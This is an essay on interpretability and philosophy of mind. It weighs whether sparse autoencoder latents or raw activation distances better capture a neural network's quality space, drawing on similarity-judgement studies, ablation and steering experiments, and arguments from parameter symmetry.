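Sparse dimensions can predict similarity judgements well if researchers fit them to those judgements. The method for doing this comes from a 2020 study by Martin Hebart and colleagues, in which people saw photographs of three objects from a set of 1,854 and chose the odd one out. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an early version of the method and gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine.

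The 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible triplets. According to *How the mind sees the world*, the 2020 study sampled only 0.14 per cent of them, with 1.46 million responses from about 5,000 people. The researchers used SPoSE, which predicts choices from inner products, to fit a short list of non-negative numbers to each object. Hebart (2025) reports in *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* that 49 dimensions were largely enough to describe the judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later set of 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million judgements, to study brain activity. Some dimensions are perceptual, such as "red" and "round", and others are conceptual, such as "animal-related".

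SPoSE starts with random numbers for each object and adjusts them until they predict people's choices, without using brain activity or a network's activations. The resulting dimensions are sparse, but they aren't features in the sense used for SAEs. SPoSE's success shows that a few non-negative dimensions can describe a set of similarities, which is encouraging for the general idea of a sparse quality space. But SAEs aren't trained on similarity judgements, so its success is no evidence that distances between SAE codes would predict those judgements.

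The objects are also very different from shades one JND apart. The 66-dimension version originally gave each kind of object a single position, based on one photograph, so an apple counted as red even though some apples are green. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the method to materials, which are closer to sensory qualities. It uses more than 1.8 million judgements about 600 photographs and finds 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

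In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues asked two models, both now several generations old, to make the same choices. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and fitted dimensions to them, keeping 66 to match the human data. The table shows how accurately these dimensions predict new choices, where chance is 33.3 per cent. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible given how inconsistent the choices were.

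| Source of choices | Accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |

The human data yielded dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model's data did. Gemini could presumably tell a red patch from a black one, so it probably lacked a colour dimension because it seldom used colour to choose between objects. Du and colleagues make the same point about people, whose choices yielded no separate dimension for vegetables. A space built from judgements about objects can therefore leave out a quality that the perceiver discriminates well, which supports Rosenthal's preference for discrimination.

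In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to VGG-16. Because the network cannot answer questions, they took its activations for three photographs from the layer before the output, found the pair with the largest inner product, and counted the remaining photograph as the network's choice. From 20 million such choices they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Similarities computed from the two sets of dimensions correlated at 0.55. More of the network's dimensions concerned visual properties, while people's were mostly about meaning.

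The 70 dimensions capture 84 per cent of the variance in the network's image-to-image similarities. We cannot tell from this result whether sparse dimensions describe the network better than raw activations do, because Mahner and colleagues computed every choice from raw activations, so raw similarity predicts all of them by definition.

### People's similarities and the network's own

Under quality-space theory, a network's space should match the network's own discriminations, and a good match with people's discriminations doesn't guarantee this. Someone with red-green colour blindness confuses some reds and greens that most people easily tell apart. A map based on most people's judgements would be wrong for this person, however well it predicted everyone else's judgements. A network's discriminations could differ from people's in the same way.

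Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 vision models, they built a table of raw similarities between 22,248 photographs and approximated it with 50 non-negative dimensions. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The more consistent half of the dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 per cent for the other half.

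Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and found that those shared across models mattered no more to a model's own similarities than the rest did. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed was 0.01. A space with only the dimensions that best predicted people's similarity judgements would leave out much of what makes two photographs similar for the network. Many of the omitted dimensions would also be hard to name, since people found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared ones.

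Du and colleagues came closer to testing raw activations against a network's own behaviour. For 48 objects, they compared the similarities implied by a model's choices with the cosines between its activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text. The similarities from Qwen2-VL's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with those from people's choices, while those from its activations had a correlation of 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

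These modest correlations suggest that raw cosines can be a poor guide to a model's own judgements, but the choice of activations may explain part of the result. Du and colleagues took Qwen2-VL's activations from the end of its image encoder. The language layers then process these activations further before the model answers, which could change which objects are similar. For Llama 3.1, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the words in an object's description. The models also judged similarity by answering a question in words, which is a different task from detecting a small change in a stimulus.

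### SAE codes and raw activations compared

*Beyond a Bag of Features* compares the two candidate spaces most directly, using words and human categories. The experimenters put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded its activations and its active SAE latents. They clustered the words by the cosine between activations or by the Jaccard similarity between sets of latents, then compared the clusters with categories from psychology, such as birds. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each figure is for the best layer, and the SAE column also takes the best of the available SAEs.

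| Language model | Raw cosine | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Raw activations did better in five of the eight models, and SAE latents did better in the three largest Gemma models. The comparison slightly favours the SAEs, because it uses the best of six for each Gemma model. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. For GPT-2 and Llama, quadrupling the number of latents changed the best score by no more than 0.002. For the least sparse Gemma SAEs, a dictionary 16 times as large raised the score in three models and lowered it in two.

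Neither measure captured finer differences within a category. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but the rankings from raw cosines and from SAE latents were both almost unrelated to people's rankings. The two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with people, partly because an SAE encodes the same activations. This pattern is also consistent with both measures reflecting similarities that belong to the network and differ from ours. If they do, we cannot use human data to decide between the two spaces.

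The experimenters also tested whether adding a property leaves the rest of a code unchanged. Adding between one and five adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that had been active for the noun. If latents stood for separate properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Suppose "shovel" has 50 active latents and adding "yellow" replaces 20 of them. The two codes then share 30 of the 70 latents active in either, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43, although both describe a shovel.

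Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption, showed broadly the same pattern as the other SAEs, which is evidence against absorption as the explanation. Many of the lost latents had been active on the noun in earlier layers, so the network may have represented the property there and something else in later layers. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable because the number of active latents is fixed, so each new one displaces an old one.

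The similarity scores and the counts of lost latents depended only on which latents were active, not on their strengths or decoder directions. All the tests used human judgements as the standard. No published study appears to have compared how well SAE codes and raw activations predict a network's own discriminations, whether of words, objects or shades of a colour.

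## Whether features found from outside can be the network's own qualities

Suppose distances between an SAE's codes matched a network's discriminations better than distances between raw activations did, whatever the dictionary's size and seed. A critic could still object that the codes don't belong to the network, because the network behaves the same without the SAE. The SAE's axes might compress the network's activity efficiently without the network ever using them.

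### The outside-tool objection

Butlin and colleagues describe quality-space theory as the view that qualities reduce to the discriminations they allow a system to make. An SAE can give clearly different codes to two inputs that the network can't tell apart. For example, a tiny change of hue can make a TopK SAE's code jump. If the network's later layers respond to both hues in the same way, only the SAE distinguishes them.

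Another difficulty is that HOT-4 concerns sparseness in the system's own neurons, and finding a sparse description of a layer's activity doesn't make the layer itself sparse.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) argues that being able to rebuild the activations by adding up features doesn't show that the features are real parts of the activations. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and many words could be rebuilt from a common stock of them. But the columns would reflect the font and the cutting, not what the words mean. Grindrod's subject is meaning, but the same point applies to qualities.

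The objection goes too far, however, if it excludes everything an analyst computes. Straight-line distance between raw activations is also an outside measure, because no layer has to calculate how far its current activations are from those for another input. Dictionary features and raw activations both need evidence that the network's own processing depends on the structure they describe.

### When a feature belongs to the network

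A defender of sparse features can reply that a feature belongs to the network, whoever found it, if later layers use it and changing it changes the network's behaviour accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes use in its working definition of a feature, which is a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition, where the model uses that correspondence to carry out a task.

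In the simplest case, a later neuron takes the sum **r**ᵀ**a** as its input, where **a** is the layer's activations and **r** is the neuron's weights. Strengthening a feature with direction **d** by a small amount ε changes that input by

$$\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{a}+\varepsilon\mathbf{d})-\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{a}=\varepsilon\,\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d}.$$

A feature with direction **d** affects the network exactly when **r**ᵀ**d** is nonzero for at least one neuron that takes input from the layer, where **r** is that neuron's input weights. This holds whether or not anyone has trained an SAE.

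Decoding a feature from a layer is not enough to show that it is one of the network's own qualities. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does.

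To be a colour quality, a latent would have to play a role in discriminating colours. Suppose crimson and scarlet differ in the strength of one latent. If an analyst sets that latent to its scarlet value while the network processes a crimson patch, the network should confuse the patch with scarlet and distinguish it from ordinary crimson. Removing the latent should increase the just noticeable differences along that dimension without affecting the discrimination of sizes. Nobody appears to have done this experiment. Bhalla and colleagues changed a language model's colour names, but they did so by moving its activations along a surface of hues rather than by changing a single latent.

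Some theories of consciousness require a later stage to reproduce the similarities. Fleming and Shea explain that, on these theories, similarities missing from the later stage won't shape conscious experience, even if they influence the perceiver's behaviour. They count Rosenthal's theory of consciousness among these theories. But his theory of mental qualities is separate from his theory of consciousness, as Berger and Brown explain in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, so the extra requirement doesn't apply to mental qualities as such.

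### Evidence from ablation and steering

Most causal tests of SAE features concern language models. Some of the clearest evidence that latents matter comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). For each task, they switched off all the latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active in at least 90 per cent of the examples. As a control, they switched off 20 random sets of the same size, whose latents were active about as often and as strongly. Before any latents were switched off, the model answered every test example correctly. The table gives the results for a TopK SAE.

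| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The chosen latents mattered more than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, though the gap was sometimes small. With a ReLU SAE, copying accuracy fell only to 95.7 per cent for the chosen latents, compared with 98.3 per cent for the random sets.

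Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many different contexts, and few had the same effect on the model's outputs each time. This is a serious problem for steering a model with one latent, but a smaller one for a quality space. Redness ought to make "tomato" more likely when the object is round and "brick" more likely when it is rectangular. A colour latent's effect on outputs could vary in this way while its effect on which colours the network can tell apart stayed consistent. These experiments didn't measure the effect on telling colours apart.

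The inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to its effects. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. They ranked latents by how their activity varied with the model's answers. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. In tests on four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions based on activations got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

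A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still be useless as a coordinate. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to store 22 features in eight neurons and matched each feature to the SAE latent with the closest direction, ignoring its sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their features were present, compared with 17 in a poor one. Bal then checked 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small and found matching latents for only seven, one of which had no causal effect.

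Some of these failures come from pairs of features with opposite directions. An SAE may have a latent for only one of them, and because latents can't be negative, that latent stays off when the other feature is present. Removing the latent then does nothing, but pushing the activations along its direction still controls the feature. If a network represented red and green this way, an SAE with only a red latent would find the right axis but leave green out of its code.

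Both kinds of intervention have known weaknesses. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that removing one latent can understate its role, because other latents may carry the same information and the model may recover it from other words in the text. An intervention can also overstate a role. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region stopped the birds' singing at once, but permanently damaging it disrupted the singing only for a while. The sudden silencing had also disturbed regions downstream.

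Steering avoids some of these problems but can push activations outside their normal range. Michael A. (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered two small language models with latents labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. One model switched to a contemplative voice, and the other began writing as a collective "we". The labels described when the latents were active, not what they caused. Steering along feature directions also damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while random changes of the same size did not. This suggests the models are unusually sensitive to these directions, but the effects went well beyond the labelled concept.

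Interventions can also succeed with directions that no SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with nearly random directions edited facts as well as ordinary SAEs did. With completely random directions, they still got scores of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. An analyst with enough directions can apparently combine them into many useful changes, so control over behaviour doesn't show that each direction is a unit of the network's processing.

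Causal tests such as ablation and steering can show that a plane in activation space belongs to the network, but they give no reason to prefer one set of latents within that plane over another. Suppose a network represents hue in a plane, and later layers read both of its coordinates. Any direction in the plane will have an effect, so a dictionary with its hue latents rotated by 22.5 degrees within the plane will pass the same tests as the original.

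### Different arrangements, same discriminations

A more ambitious argument for features compares two networks that represent the same features along directions that overlap differently. If the later layers of each network recover the features perfectly and use them in the same way, the two networks will give the same output for every input and discriminate the same stimuli. If discriminations determine qualities, the networks also have the same qualities. But the distances between their raw activations differ, because they depend on how the directions overlap. So raw distances can't define the quality space of both networks, but distances computed from the features can.

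The premise that different arrangements can produce identical behaviour is secure. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, which turn an input **x** into the output *W*₂*W*₁**x**. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,\mathbf{x}=W_2W_1\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The hidden activations change from *W*₁**x** to *QW*₁**x**, but the output stays the same. The activations can vary so much that Braun and colleagues could arrange those for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without making the network any worse at its task.

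For example, suppose one hidden neuron encodes hue and another encodes size. Patch A has activations (0, 0), patch B has (3, 0) and patch C has (0, 1), so A is closer to C than to B. If we multiply the size neuron's activations by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network behaves exactly as before, but A is now closer to B (a distance of 3) than to C (a distance of 10).

The same happens in nonlinear networks. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found pairs of ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. One way to produce such a pair is to add a neuron that later layers don't use, duplicate it and increase its activity. Distances between raw activations then reflect activity that has no effect on the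 output.

These examples also count against distances between sparse codes. In an SAE with decoder directions of length 1, the size latent would become ten times as strong, as the neuron did. The SAE would also learn to represent the ignored neuron, since its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. To get the same space for both networks, the analyst would have to leave out latents the network doesn't use and put the rest on a common scale.

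Measuring distances by their effects avoids both problems without a dictionary. Let *J* be the matrix of gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's activations. A small change **δ** in the activations changes the outputs by about *J***δ**, so its length can be defined as

$$\lVert J\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert .$$

When the activations are multiplied by *Q* and the next layer compensates, *J* becomes *JQ*⁻¹ and **δ** becomes *Q***δ**, so the length stays the same. Ignored neurons contribute nothing to it. Adding up such lengths resembles Rosenthal's construction, but the result depends on how the analyst selects and scales the outputs.

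The argument for features is strongest when the features are sparse and can be recovered from the layer. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* proves that if two networks with the same features both meet the standard condition from compressed sensing, a perfect recovery method will return the same features from each, apart from their order and sign. But that condition also limits the error in raw distances, so there is least reason to prefer features over raw activations when the argument for features is strongest.

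When the features can't be recovered, the networks may not make the same discriminations. The toy networks with eight neurons probably lost different features, so they would confuse different inputs. The argument also fails if later layers use the overlap, as when "December" made "Christmas" more likely, because changing the arrangement would then change what the network does.

Agreement on a coarse task isn't enough either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that two networks with the same information for a detailed task also have the same information for any simpler task derived from it, but the reverse need not hold. For example, two networks might name the same fruits equally well while only one distinguishes crimson from scarlet.

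Internal noise gives raw distance a role again. Suppose every neuron has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Even with the best possible readout, how well the network can discriminate two inputs depends on

$$d'=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}(x)-\mathbf{a}(y)\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

With internal noise, two arrangements that would otherwise behave identically will confuse different pairs of stimuli, and raw distance will predict which pairs. So raw distance could be a better guide in brains, which are noisy, than in artificial networks that run without internal noise.

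Trained networks' hidden similarities may also be less free to vary than these constructions suggest. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights, but not in the input, forces these similarities to reflect the network's task. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a function determines the similarities uniquely, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Training often penalises large weights, which may push networks towards such solutions but doesn't guarantee that they reach them.

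### How much depends on the dictionary

Retraining an SAE changes how the analyst describes a network's qualities but leaves the qualities themselves unchanged. How much of the description changes depends on which of Fleming and Shea's two versions of the quality-space hypothesis is correct.

In the bolder version, the whole structure shapes each quality. Two dictionaries that arrange the greens differently then also imply different qualities for red, even if they arrange every shade of red the same way. An analyst would need the right structure for all colours before describing any one of them. Since dictionaries vary with their size and seed, this version makes it very hard to read qualities from any single SAE.

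In the modest version, only relations between qualities that are present together matter. If a network is shown crimson next to green, two dictionaries need to match only on how those two colours are related, and can differ on yellow. Fleming and Shea attribute this version to Rosenthal, because he holds that a perceiver can appreciate the relation between two qualities only when they occur at the same time. The choice of dictionary then matters less, but the dictionaries must still match on the colours present, and they are least reliable for colours that differ only slightly.

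Fleming and Shea suggest testing the bolder version in brains by changing the structure of the activation space and then recreating exactly the same local pattern of activity. They compare this to cutting a piece out of a paper map, which leaves the other places where they were. If the bolder version is right, the experience should differ even though the pattern is the same.

An analyst could do this precisely in an artificial network by disabling the weights that produce the patterns for green and then copying in the old pattern for red. But if the later layers were untouched, they would receive the same numbers as before and produce the same output, so the network's behaviour could not reveal any change in red. A discrimination-based theory that builds the space from small local steps would give no reason to think that red had changed.

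### Possible positions

Fleming and Shea describe it as a core claim of the field that distances between patterns of neural activity account for similarities in experience, and Demin and colleagues propose the same measure for artificial systems. The hardest cases for this raw-geometry position are networks that behave identically but have different distances between their activations. A defender can say that such networks have different qualities, but must then give up the idea that discriminations alone determine qualities. A defender can also limit the claim to networks with internal noise or with the kind of weights that training usually produces.

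On one view, the features a dictionary finds are real parts of the network's qualities. Bricken and colleagues came closest to this view when they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return a network's true features, though they weren't writing about mental qualities. Grindrod considers a similar view of word meanings and raises an objection that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made to definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, it is hard to say what that other part could be without colour. A dictionary with separate latents for colour and red raises the same puzzle, because an analyst can switch off the colour latent and leave the red one on. The resulting state might have no place in the quality space, since no stimulus would normally produce it.

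One position is that several descriptions of a network can be equally good. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary to suit the task, and Hu and colleagues stress that SAE features are not a unique way to break down a network's activity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) makes a related point about measures of similarity, each of which rests on the assumption that certain differences between representations don't matter. Applied to qualities, this position works well for axes, since two sets of axes can describe the same distances. It works less well when one dictionary puts scarlet closer to crimson than to orange and another reverses the order, because if the network's discriminations settle the order, one of the dictionaries is wrong.

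One option is to count only what is invariant across dictionaries as the network's own qualities. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to look for structure that persists when the method changes, such as subspaces that recur when individual features don't. Song and colleagues urge the field to prioritise consistency between SAEs. Neither group applies the idea to qualities, but Grindrod defends something close to it for meaning. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had asked which space determines whether two words are similar, since words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod answers that no single space does, and that a word's meaning lies in its relations to its neighbours, which many spaces can represent. Rosenthal also builds his quality space from relations between neighbours, so the approach suits his theory. But dictionaries may share biases, and what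 they have in common may be too coarse to separate neighbouring shades.

One possible position, which none of these works defends, is that there is no fact of the matter about whether features found from outside are the network's own qualities. A network without internal noise has just-noticeable differences only once someone chooses a level of noise and a set of outputs to measure. If different reasonable choices put the same colours in different orders, the network may have no single quality space for a dictionary or a raw distance to match. The case for this position is much weaker if the order stays the same under all reasonable choices, at least for the colours tested.
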